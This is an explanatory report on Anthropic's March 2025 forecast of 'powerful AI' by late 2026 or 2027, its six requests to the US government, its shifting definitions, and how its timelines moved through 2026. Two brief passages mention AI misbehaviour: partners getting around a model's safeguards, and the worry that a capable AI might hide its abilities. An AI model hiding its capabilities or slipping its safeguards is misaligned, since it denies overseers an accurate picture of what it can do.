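# Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 and its requests to the US government

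## The forecast and the March 2025 requests in outline

In March 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, told the US government that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could exist as soon as late 2026. The forecast appeared in a ten-page response to a White House call for policy ideas. In the same document Anthropic made six requests, including tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips abroad, work to give the government its own ability to test AI models, and 50 gigawatts of new electric power for the AI industry by 2027.

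### Anthropic and Dario Amodei

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They left because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). One of them, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive. He holds a doctorate in biophysics and, as OpenAI's vice president of research, led a team studying how AI models improve as they get larger. His sister Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Anthropic says requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the public.

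Anthropic's leaders have described advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence, yet the company competes to make the most capable models. In March 2025 it counted itself among the ten most valuable private companies in the United States. Huamani reports that it was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. Anthropic's staff see their own models before the public does, so the expectations behind its policy advice draw on information that outsiders lack. The company also buys enormous quantities of chips and power and had government agencies as customers, so it stood to gain from several of its requests.

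### The White House request

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI order the same day. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave three senior White House advisers 180 days to produce a plan for doing so.

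The call for ideas followed on 6 February from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Anyone could answer. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) limited each response to 15 pages, set a deadline of 15 March, and listed about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, national security, government procurement and export controls. NITRD, the federal computing-research program that collected the responses, has published 10,068 of them.

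The officials had also said they wanted the plan to keep the United States ahead in AI and spare private companies burdensome rules. This gave companies good reason to present their proposals as ways of staying ahead of China, whatever other reasons they had for them. Anthropic did so from its first sentence, which endorses the goal of American "dominance and leadership". The submission's wording is therefore imperfect evidence of Anthropic's motives. So is its choice of subjects, because the government had named most of them beforehand.

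### Chips, compute and model weights

Most of what Anthropic asked for concerns the materials from which companies make AI, and a handful of technical terms recur.

Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts itself until it predicts the data well. Customers then use the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, a stage engineers call inference. Both stages require computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialized chips, housed by the thousand in data centers, and the electricity to run them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that leases and other deals commit Anthropic to paying $900 billion for compute and the infrastructure around it over the years ahead, with $70 billion of that due within twelve months.

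Companies spend on this scale because of scaling laws, the experimental finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. In a July 2025 statement, Anthropic added a more recent finding that the newest models also do better when they have more compute to use during a task. Despite the name, scaling laws are trends fitted to past results, and they predict a model's average error better than they predict which skills will appear in a given year.

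A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a model loses the label as more capable ones appear. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and described it as the most capable commercial system by many measures. It was a frontier model when the company wrote to the White House, but it is far from being one now.

Model weights are the numbers, often many billions, that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Some companies, including Anthropic, keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. Others publish their weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in early 2025, some weeks before Anthropic wrote its response.

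Export controls are US government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them. In AI they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make chips. The reasoning follows from the scaling laws, because if capability depends on compute, a country that cannot buy enough good chips will find it hard to train frontier models. Anthropic treats the theft of weights as a matter of trade policy for the same reason, since a thief who copies the weights gets the product of the restricted chips without needing the chips for training. The government can also apply export controls to AI models themselves. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the administration imposed a temporary export control on a new Anthropic system and limited its use by people from outside the United States, after partners of the company had found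 ways around its safeguards.

### The submission and its six requests

Anthropic sent its response on 6 March 2025, nine days before the deadline. The response briefly describes the company, then defines "powerful AI", Anthropic's term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on long tasks through a computer. It then forecasts, on the basis of current research, that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic worded the forecast more firmly in the web post that announced the submission.

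The requests fill the remaining pages, in two parts. Three come under the heading of national security and three under prosperity. In the order in which Anthropic made them, they are:

1. On testing, the government should build the capacity to examine any powerful AI model, American or foreign, for uses and misuses that affect national security, and should keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests models (the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, later in 2025).
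2. On export controls, it should tighten the rules on chips, above all by covering the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that the existing rules left out, and should restrict the export of certain model weights.
3. On laboratory security, it should help the leading AI companies guard against theft by sharing intelligence with them, speeding up security clearances for their staff and writing new security standards for the places where models run.
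4. On energy, it should consider a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and should speed up permits for power lines and data centers.
5. On government adoption, it should find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and give them AI systems to help with it.
6. On economic monitoring, it should add questions about AI to the Census Bureau's surveys, track how investment in compute relates to growth, and study what AI might do to the tax base.

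These requests differ enormously in size. A new survey question costs almost nothing, whereas the fifty gigawatts of power that Anthropic wanted in under three years is roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. The requests also differ in how much they would demand of Anthropic itself. Most would have the government spend money, remove obstacles or restrict foreign buyers. Anthropic came closest to proposing a rule for AI companies in its discussion of testing, where it wrote that developers should have to test their systems if evidence shows that AI poses critical risks to national security. At that point, it requested only the people and equipment the government would need to judge the evidence.

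In the closing pages of the submission, Anthropic said that one aim throughout was to give the government better information about what AI can do, its economic effects, and how AI companies protect their models. That aim fits the proposals on testing and economic monitoring well but hardly fits the power target.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, describe it as a 28-page strategy that recommends actions to federal agencies without formally binding them. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Three executive orders released alongside the plan do bind the agencies, as IAPP's *AI in every home* explains. One aimed to speed up permits for data centers and another to promote exports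 of American AI.

Anthropic was mostly pleased with the plan. In its July statement, it said that many of the recommendations reflected its own response, and it praised those on energy permits, federal adoption and model testing. It objected to the administration's recent decision to allow exports of H20 chips to China, and it wanted the plan to do more to make AI companies publish their safety practices. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's submission influenced the plan, because over ten thousand others also submitted responses, and the administration had listed energy and export controls as topics before Anthropic responded.

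The White House didn't need Anthropic's forecast to agree with the company, either. In its summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House argues from a race for global dominance and gives no date by which powerful AI might exist. According to the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the obstacle to adopting AI is the slowness of large organizations, and not necessarily a shortage of good models. That is a reason to act promptly even if AI improved no further.

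Agencies have carried out the plan unevenly. The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations and checked the public record for each as of 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed a public administrative step for seven, partly implemented 54, and were working on nine. There was too little public information to judge the other 33. Agencies had made more progress on recommendations they could meet by issuing a document than on those that required building something. This pattern is awkward for a forecast that pointed to late 2026 or 2027, because a power plant takes years to build.

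### What the date has to do with the requests

The administration could accept much of Anthropic's list on other grounds, and the requests need not all follow from the forecast, although its place near the front of the submission suggests that they do. Only the energy request carries a deadline. In arguing for testing, Anthropic spoke of dramatic advances over the next two to four years, which extends to 2029. The company also said that its recommendations built on its earlier policy work, so it had favored some of them before it included this forecast in a letter to the White House.

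A company may ask for a measure because it expects powerful AI by a certain date and wants the measure in place by then. It may also ask because it thinks that date is merely possible and that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. Other reasons don't depend on a date. Chip smuggling breaks US law in any year, and a company that runs its models in giant data centers wants plentiful power whatever it believes about 2027. When a request has several of these motives, it matters which would be enough on its own. The answer may differ for the chip controls, the testing of models and the fifty gigawatts of power.

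## What Anthropic means by "powerful AI"

Anthropic has described "powerful AI" in several ways that don't quite match. Dario Amodei published the fullest description five months before the submission.

### Six properties, then four

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay about AI's potential benefits, lists six properties of powerful AI. Amodei expected a model broadly like the chatbots of the time, but said it might have a new design or involve several models working together. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay about AI's dangers, repeats all six properties, while Anthropic's March 2025 submission lists only four.

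| Property | Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering |
| Interfaces | Uses everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), with more skill than the most capable humans | Uses the same tools, at no stated level of skill |
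| Long tasks | Works alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary | The same |
| Physical tools | Has no body, but controls robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Controls robots, laboratory equipment and manufacturing tools through digital connections |
| Copies and speed | The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Absent |
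| Cooperation | The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do | Absent |

Amodei illustrates the required intellect with proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. By intelligence he means general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He named no test for it. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering, and laureates in other fields won for particular discoveries, which don't provide a score that a model could match. The Nobel comparison works best as shorthand for the very best human experts, and careful people could disagree for a long time about whether a model had reached that level.

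Amodei based the speed in his definition on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Those models were already fast enough but lacked the required ability. He expected data centers large enough to run millions of copies by about 2027.

Anthropic's wording in the submission is looser in several places. A system need only equal a Nobel laureate. Willison (2025), in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, quotes Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, using the same "match or exceed", so the phrase was probably deliberate. The difference may not matter much, because a model that equals the best experts could surpass them soon afterwards if progress continues at the pace Amodei describes. A bigger concession is that the submission sets no standard for how well the system uses a computer, so a model could operate every program in an office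 clumsily and still satisfy that line.

The list of fields also no longer includes writing. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his one lasting doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel. Leaving writing out makes the list easier to satisfy, whatever Anthropic's reason was.

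### Why the number of copies matters

Anthropic's submission kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Amodei had coined to summarize all six properties. The phrase depends on the two missing properties, because a single copy of one system that was as good as a laureate and no faster would satisfy the remaining four.

A million copies working at ten times human speed would do roughly the thinking of ten million people, and at a hundred times human speed, that of a hundred million. Amodei's own illustrations vary about as widely, from 10 million polymaths in an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider to 50 million people in his 2026 essay. The multiplication overstates what the copies would achieve, because they would often have to wait for slow software or for physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture.

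Still, Amodei's arguments about national power all depend on large numbers. A single artificial laureate would hardly change the balance of power, because every large country already has human ones. In the 2026 essay, he asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when the 50 million appear, able to take ten mental actions for every one of ours. He told Schneider that such a population would speed up a country's economy and science and help it analyze intelligence and control drone swarms. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he contrasts a world in which both the United States and China have these "countries" with one in which only the United States and its allies do.

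The ability to run millions of copies depends on the owner's hardware as well as the model. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of the essay on the web forum LessWrong, expects China and others to steal the first such models almost at once. Another possibility raised there is that the thieves would lack the compute to compete. A thief with a few servers would have powerful AI by the submission's list but not by Amodei's.

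The submission does refer readers to *Machines of Loving Grace* for a fuller account, and some of its arguments don't depend on there being many copies of the model. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, for example, needs only one competent adviser. But Anthropic also told officials that a country of geniuses would fundamentally transform the economy, and that claim does depend on many copies.

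### Other names for it

In the January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". This sets a lower standard of intellect, since a model could outdo almost everyone and still fall short of a Nobel laureate. But "almost all things" covers far more than science, engineering and writing. Taken literally, it includes physical work such as plumbing, which a system without a body can't do. Amodei still treats the two descriptions as referring to the same event, and a few lines later he calls the resulting systems countries of geniuses.

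By May 2026 Anthropic was using the term "transformative AI". Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), equates this with the intelligence of the country of geniuses but lists no properties. "Transformative" describes an effect on the world, whereas Anthropic's earlier wording describes abilities. The paper does distinguish the two, treating leadership in model intelligence and domestic adoption of AI as separate fronts of the competition. But in its hopeful scenario for 2028, the country of geniuses is already a reality across finance, healthcare and other industries, which would require adoption as well as invention. The 2028 scenario and the 2025 forecast may therefore concern different events.

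Anthropic uses "powerful AI" instead of the more familiar "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. AGI usually means a machine about as capable as a person at most mental work, but people draw the line in different places. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he found the term imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. In an interview that Singju Post transcribed, he called both "AGI" and "superintelligence" totally meaningless and likened them to marketing terms. He has a point about the imprecision. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports his sister Daniela's view that AI had already passed AGI by some definitions, but a month later Amodei told Patel that he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI".

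Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* objects that only a tiny AI community associates AGI with science fiction, and that Amodei's definition will sound like science fiction to nearly everyone else. That is a fair comment on tone, but his list, unlike the bare term "AGI", gives people some abilities they can check for, at least roughly.

Superintelligence is harder to distinguish from powerful AI. A commenter on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, another LessWrong post, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains. Bostrom counts a system as superintelligent if it thinks much faster than people, combines many smaller minds into something far more capable, or thinks vastly better than people do. Amodei's six properties would seem to meet this definition on speed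 and numbers, because they include millions of cooperating copies running at ten times human speed or more. The submission's four properties do not necessarily meet it, because they could describe a single system that only equals a Nobel laureate.

By quality, the post's author means a mind so much cleverer than ours that it could get around obstacles such as slow experiments, and he or she doubts that Amodei expects one. A commenter quotes remarks by Amodei to the interviewer Ross Douthat that partly support this. Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses, because someone must still try things in the world and comply with the law or change it. Other commenters reply that human ability varies widely even though every brain runs on about 20 watts, so the useful limits of intelligence are probably far above us. Anthropic's forecast doesn't depend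 on who is right, since no version of its definition requires such a mind.

### Three hard cases

A system that proves famous theorems but fails at ordinary office projects, such as assembling a budget from a dozen departments' spreadsheets, does not meet either version of the definition. Mathematics is only one field, and the office work tests whether a system can carry out long tasks on a computer as a capable employee would. Amodei reads his definition this way too. When Patel asked about his video editors, who spend months learning his and his audience's tastes, Amodei said the country of geniuses would be able to do that job. In a note to the 2026 essay, he also distinguished writing all the code from doing a software engineer's whole job.

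A system that failed one office project in ten would be harder to classify, because both lists contain the word "most" and neither includes an error rate. Amodei suspects uneven abilities may not matter in the end, because models are improving fairly evenly at everything, but that is a prediction about later models and doesn't settle how to classify this one.

A different system might match the best experts in every field but need so much hardware that nobody could run millions of copies. It would meet the submission's definition, which doesn't mention cost or the number of copies, but not Amodei's, even if it surpassed the experts. With two million chips, a company could run two million copies if each needed one chip, but only 20,000 if each needed a hundred, which is closer to the size of a large university than a country. Developers may well face this problem, because models give better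 answers when they use more compute on each task, which leaves less for other copies.

Amodei's definition does not specify a price. It requires that the training hardware be able to run the copies, but each copy could still cost more per hour than a human expert. Amodei wrote in 2024 that people might keep an economic role for a little while after the "country of geniuses" exists, partly because AI could remain expensive at some tasks.

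A system that its developer hasn't released still meets both definitions if it has the listed abilities, because neither list mentions customers or the public. Amodei's definition requires enough hardware to run millions of copies, but no company has to be running them.

However, outsiders might not know if a laboratory had built powerful AI. Amodei told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong response, objects that a laboratory might reach that level and conceal it, or that a capable system with its own aims might hide its abilities. This worry seems reasonable, at least for the first months. The possibility of concealment also makes the forecast easier to confirm than to refute, because a laboratory could have such a system by a given date without having shown it publicly.

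### Arrival and diffusion

Amodei distinguishes the arrival of powerful AI from the time when it changes most people's lives. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the medical and economic gains he hopes for come over the five to ten years after it arrives. In the 2026 essay, he thought AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years but could take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He explained in a note that many social consequences might take a few years longer than the technology.

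He told Patel that the models' ability is growing exponentially and that their spread through the economy, or diffusion, is also exponential but lags behind. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the country of geniuses after a year or two, or possibly as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve a new tool, and managers have to justify its cost and then explain it to thousands of employees. Medicine takes longer still because, even if AI invents a cure, people have to test it, get it approved, manufacture it and deliver it.

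The distinction affects how Amodei spends Anthropic's money, because he could be right about when powerful AI arrives and still ruin the company by misjudging how quickly it spreads through the economy. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order compute long before it knows its income. Amodei told Patel that a company that bought enough compute for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and then earned $800 billion would go bankrupt.

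Patel suspects that people often blame slow adoption for things the models can't do. He argued that employers hire humans all the time, although hiring is risky and a new employee takes months to become useful. An AI could read a company's whole message archive in minutes, and the company could then copy one that had proved itself. Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can set it up very easily, but large companies adopt it many months later than startups do, so some of the delay has nothing to do with ability. Patel's argument is stronger for powerful AI, though, because a system that met the definition could do much of the work of integrating itself into a company. The remaining delays would mostly involve things that need other people's consent, such as budgets, drug approvals and changes in the law.

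AI can also have social effects before powerful AI arrives. In the submission, Anthropic expected more visible, large-scale economic effects to start in 2025, when models still fell well short of its definition. Employment figures are therefore a poor guide to whether powerful AI exists.

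## How firmly Anthropic stated the date, from 2024 to 2026

Between October 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic and Dario Amodei gave a date for powerful AI, or for something very similar, in at least eight documents. Nearly all the dates fall between 2026 and 2030, but the statements commit Anthropic to very different claims. For example, if powerful AI first appears in 2040, that would make "it will come by 2029" false but not "it could come in 2026".

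### Four strengths of claim

The weakest kind of dated forecast gives an earliest date, usually with "could", "as early as" or "as soon as". A forecaster who sees only a 5 or 10 percent chance of arrival around that date can honestly say this, and a late arrival won't refute it. Someone who claims a substantial chance means a probability large enough to plan around, perhaps a quarter or more, though arrival by the date may still be less likely than not. Someone who gives a best guess ("most likely", "we expect") normally thinks arrival by the date is more likely than not. Someone who is nearly certain ("almost certainly" or a plain "will") sees perhaps a 5 or 10 percent chance of being wrong.

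These percentages are rough, because people use the words differently and Anthropic attached no numbers to the statements below.

After governments and AI companies met at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic published a statement calling the meeting a missed opportunity and asking for more urgency. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lawmakers were moving far too slowly for the technology, and he proposed laws to close the gap.

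| Date | Document | Wording | Implied window | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "as early as 2026", or "much longer" | From 2026, with no end | Earliest date |
| January 2025 | Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | January 2026 to December 2027 | Best guess |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Paris statement | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" | From 2026, with the limit below | Earliest date |
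| February 2025 | Anthropic, Paris statement | "almost certainly no later than 2030" | By December 2030 | Near-certainty |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | From late 2026, with no end | Earliest date |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "will be built during this Administration" | By 20 January 2029 | Near-certainty |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, announcement | "we expect", in "late 2026 or early 2027" | About October 2026 to March 2027 | Best guess |
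| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | From January 2027, with no end | Earliest date |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "decent chance" in one to two years | By January 2028 | Substantial chance |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "very strong chance" in the next few years | By about 2029 | Between best guess and near-certainty |
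| May 2026 | Anthropic, *2028* | "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived" | By some time in 2028 | Best guess |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "likely", if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Best guess, on a condition |

### From "much longer" to "most likely"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei committed himself to very little. He gave an earliest date for powerful AI but no latest date, which is compatible with almost any expectation. The Decoder's news report on the essay, *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, fairly interpreted his words "much longer" as an admission that he had no clear timeline.

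Three months later, in the DeepSeek essay, Amodei was much firmer, writing that the technology would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He said DeepSeek's cheap new models didn't change this, because he had always assumed in his calculations that costs would fall at roughly that rate. So he had probably been working with those years for some time, and the October essay may have understated what he believed.

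"Most likely" could mean more probable than not, or only more probable than any other two-year period, which might be true even at a probability of 35 percent. The stronger meaning fits the essay better, because Amodei contrasts only two worlds for 2026–2027, and the technology already exists in both.

In the Paris statement, Anthropic was more guarded about the same years ("possibly") but added an outer limit of 2030, of which it was almost certain. The outer limit is more useful for checking the forecast because Anthropic can't later say it had only called the outcome possible, though people may still argue at the end of 2030 about what counts as a country of geniuses.

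### The submission and its announcement

The submission and the web post that announced it contain the same list of four properties, word for word, but different forecasts. Anthropic told the government that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, but told readers of its website that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The web post thus presented the earliest date as the expected one and left out most of 2027. Someone who read only the post would have concluded that powerful AI was about two years away at most, whereas the forecast in the submission also allowed for it to arrive long afterward.

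In the announcement, Anthropic also credited this expectation to Amodei, "as our CEO Dario Amodei writes" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The 2024 essay doesn't state that expectation or give a range ending in early 2027. It says powerful AI could come in 2026 but could also take much longer, and it mentions 2027 only in connection with the size of data centers. Whoever drafted the announcement may have combined the two dates, or may have meant to credit Amodei only with the general idea, but the sentence attributes the date to him. In the submission, Anthropic had cited the essay only as further reading.

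The submission is probably the better guide to what the company believed. It was the formal document, and its wording is close to that of the Paris statement a month earlier and Amodei's essay the following January. Still, the announcement exaggerated an existing view. Amodei's own best guess in January 2025 ran to the end of 2027, only nine months later than the announcement's. The writer of the announcement also meant to persuade people that powerful AI would arrive soon, since the next lines cite Anthropic's newest products, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, as further evidence.

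### "During this Administration"

On the first page of the submission, before defining its terms, Anthropic wrote: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The sentence has no qualifier such as "could" or "expect". Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so the forecast covered a little under four years.

This claim is compatible with the forecast on the next page, since powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 and also be certain to arrive by early 2029. But the claim is much riskier for Anthropic. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the company can point out that it only said "could", but it won't have that defense if powerful AI still hasn't arrived by 21 January 2029.

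"Powerful AI technology" in this sentence seems to refer to Anthropic's definition, which follows a few paragraphs later under its own heading. Because the phrase comes before the definition, it could instead mean any AI that is powerful, which already existed when Anthropic sent the sentence, but that reading seems strained. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic was also using the sentence to tell new officials that all this would happen while they were in office, and "may well be built" would have been less effective for that purpose.

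The claim is also bolder than Anthropic's Paris statement of the month before, in which the company was almost certain only about 2030, nearly two years later. A forecaster who is almost certain of 2030 should be a little less certain of January 2029, unless they think the extra two years add almost nothing to the probability.

### One forecast that fits nearly everything

Nearly all of the statements from early 2025 can fit a single set of probabilities, even though they look inconsistent. The table gives two invented forecasts that someone might have made in March 2025. Both assume that powerful AI won't arrive before 2026.

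| Arrival | Slower forecast | Running total | Faster forecast | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of March 2027 | 20% | 20% | 55% | 55% |
| April to December 2027 | 35% | 55% | 20% | 75% |
| January 2028 to 20 January 2029 | 35% | 90% | 15% | 90% |
| 21 January 2029 to the end of 2030 | 6% | 96% | 6% | 96% |
| After 2030, or never | 4% | 100% | 4% | 100% |

Someone who held the slower forecast could honestly say that powerful AI could exist by early 2027, because she would give that a 20 percent chance. She could also say that it will exist by January 2029, if she accepts a one in ten chance of being wrong, and that it will almost certainly exist by the end of 2030. She could agree with Amodei that 2026–2027 is the most likely time, since her forecast puts 55 percent of the probability in those two years.

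She thinks the odds are four to one against powerful AI arriving by early 2027, so she could not say she expects it by then. To say that, she would need something like the faster forecast, which puts more than half of the probability before April 2027. She would have to move 35 percentage points into that period from later in 2027 and from 2028. Her probabilities for arrival by January 2029 and by 2030 would not change, so Anthropic's confidence about those outer limits is no evidence for the announcement's date.

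Even the faster forecast is a lenient test of the announcement, which puts arrival inside a window of about six months. Any chance of arrival before October 2026 shouldn't count toward that window. The slower forecast doesn't support the announcement even if "we expect" only picks out the single likeliest half-year, as a defender might argue. It gives at most 20 percentage points to the half-year from October 2026 to March 2027, and about 23 points per six months to the rest of 2027.

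### The statements of 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the earliest timing he gave, that powerful AI may materialize as soon as the next one to two years. Amodei introduced that timing with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", and he stayed closer to that essay than the announcement had, because he kept the possibility of a much longer wait. But he replaced the calendar year 2026 with "one to two years". That would have been a reasonable paraphrase in October 2024, when the start of 2026 was about fifteen months away, but counted from January 2026 it points to 2027 at the earliest.

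A few paragraphs later he gave the most exact forecast in the series, with a decent chance that powerful AI would arrive in the next one to two years and a very strong chance that it would arrive in the next few. He called this an intuition and made it the working assumption of the essay. Earlier he had warned that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to square with a very strong chance. He also argued that AI "cannot possibly" be more than a few years from surpassing people at essentially everything if the exponential improvement continues, though he granted that this wasn't certain. In a note he wrote that he had grown more confident over time that AI would overtake human ability across the board, which doesn't necessarily mean he had grown more confident that it would happen soon.

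In its May 2026 paper on China, Anthropic described 2028 as a time when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. That year ends three weeks before Trump's term does, so the date is nearly the same as the deadline on the submission's first page, though Anthropic wrote "expect" in place of "will". It sounded more eager elsewhere in the paper, where it wrote that the country of geniuses may be close at hand. Anthropic may also have chosen 2028 partly because it wanted to contrast two futures in which the technology already exists, and needed a date late enough for that but early enough to worry Congress.

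A month later Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for just another year or two. The strength of this forecast depends on how likely the laws are to hold. If there is an 80 percent chance that they do, and a 75 percent chance of powerful AI in that case, the combined probability is 60 percent. A skeptic who gave the laws only a 50 percent chance of holding would get 37.5 percent. Amodei evidently considers it fairly safe to assume that they will hold, because he cites more than a decade of evidence for them.

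By September Amodei was asking for a delay. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports that he called the pace of progress a warning sign and a reason to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his belief that "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He gave the length of a delay, not a date. His remark implies that in mid-September 2026 he thought models hadn't yet reached those levels, although "critical levels" and powerful AI may not be the same thing.

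Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so companies have good reason to word it carefully. The warnings that commentators have quoted from it concern the speed of progress and give no date for powerful AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the filing closely and lists ten main takeaways. One is that the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and none is a date for powerful AI.

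*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights a more telling passage, in which the company warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". This is a sensible warning to give investors, but it also makes the March 2025 announcement look overconfident. A company that might miss an acceleration while it is happening can hardly predict two years ahead, to within six months, when that acceleration will produce powerful AI.

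### How far the window has moved

When Anthropic wrote to the White House in March 2025, late 2026 was about 20 months away, counting to mid-November. In June 2026, the near end of Amodei's "a year or two" was June 2027, 12 months away. The earliest forecast date had therefore moved about seven months later over those fifteen months. Only about two of the seven months were added between the submission and the January 2026 essay. The other five were added between January and June 2026, when Amodei used almost the same phrase twice.

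Measured from the submission's "2027", the latest date in the forecast moved about six months, from December 2027 to June 2028. Measured from the announcement's "early 2027", it moved fifteen months, the same amount of time that had passed, so the forecast put powerful AI at most two years away in both March 2025 and June 2026.

These figures are more precise than the statements they are based on. Someone who estimated nine to twenty months would probably also say "a year or two."

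A forecaster who updates changes the date for a reason, while one whose dates merely slip always puts the event the same distance away. The passage of time is a good reason to update because it rules out the earliest dates, but alone it explains very little here. Suppose the slower forecaster had put 5 of her first 20 points before June 2026. Once June came without powerful AI, she would remove those 5 points and scale up the rest. The date by which she thought arrival as likely as not would move about three weeks, from late November 2027 to mid-December.

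The change in the strength of the claims explains more. In March 2025 Anthropic gave late 2026 as the earliest date powerful AI could arrive, whereas in June 2026 Amodei was describing when it was likely to arrive. Within the same forecast, the likely date is later than the earliest one. The slower forecaster gives about a 55 percent chance of arrival by January 2028 and about a 70 percent chance by June 2028. Without changing her forecast, she could have said in January 2026 that there was a decent chance of arrival within two years, and in June 2026 that arrival within two years was likely.

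That defense works for the submission but not for the announcement. Anyone who held the faster forecast thought there was a 75 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2027. In January 2026, they would have had no reason to speak of only a decent chance within two years, unless progress had been disappointing in the meantime. Either Anthropic became less confident during 2025 or the announcement overstated its confidence. The second seems more likely, because the company's more careful wording dates from the same month as the announcement.

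The way Amodei presented the change does look like slippage. In January 2026 he introduced a window that opened in 2027 as something he had already written in 2024. A forecaster who wanted people to check his accuracy would have put the old date beside the new one and explained the difference. Relative dates make the change easy to overlook, because "one to two years" moves forward each time it is repeated. The outer limits are a better test, and so far they have held. The June 2026 window and the May paper's 2028 both end before 20 January 2029.

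A deliberate slowdown would make Anthropic's forecast harder to judge. If AI companies followed the advice to slow down that PBS News reported in September, and this delayed powerful AI by two years, the end of Amodei's June window would move from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Anthropic would then have been wrong to tell the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", because of a delay that its chief executive had recommended.

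## The reasons for the date and how it stands in December 2026

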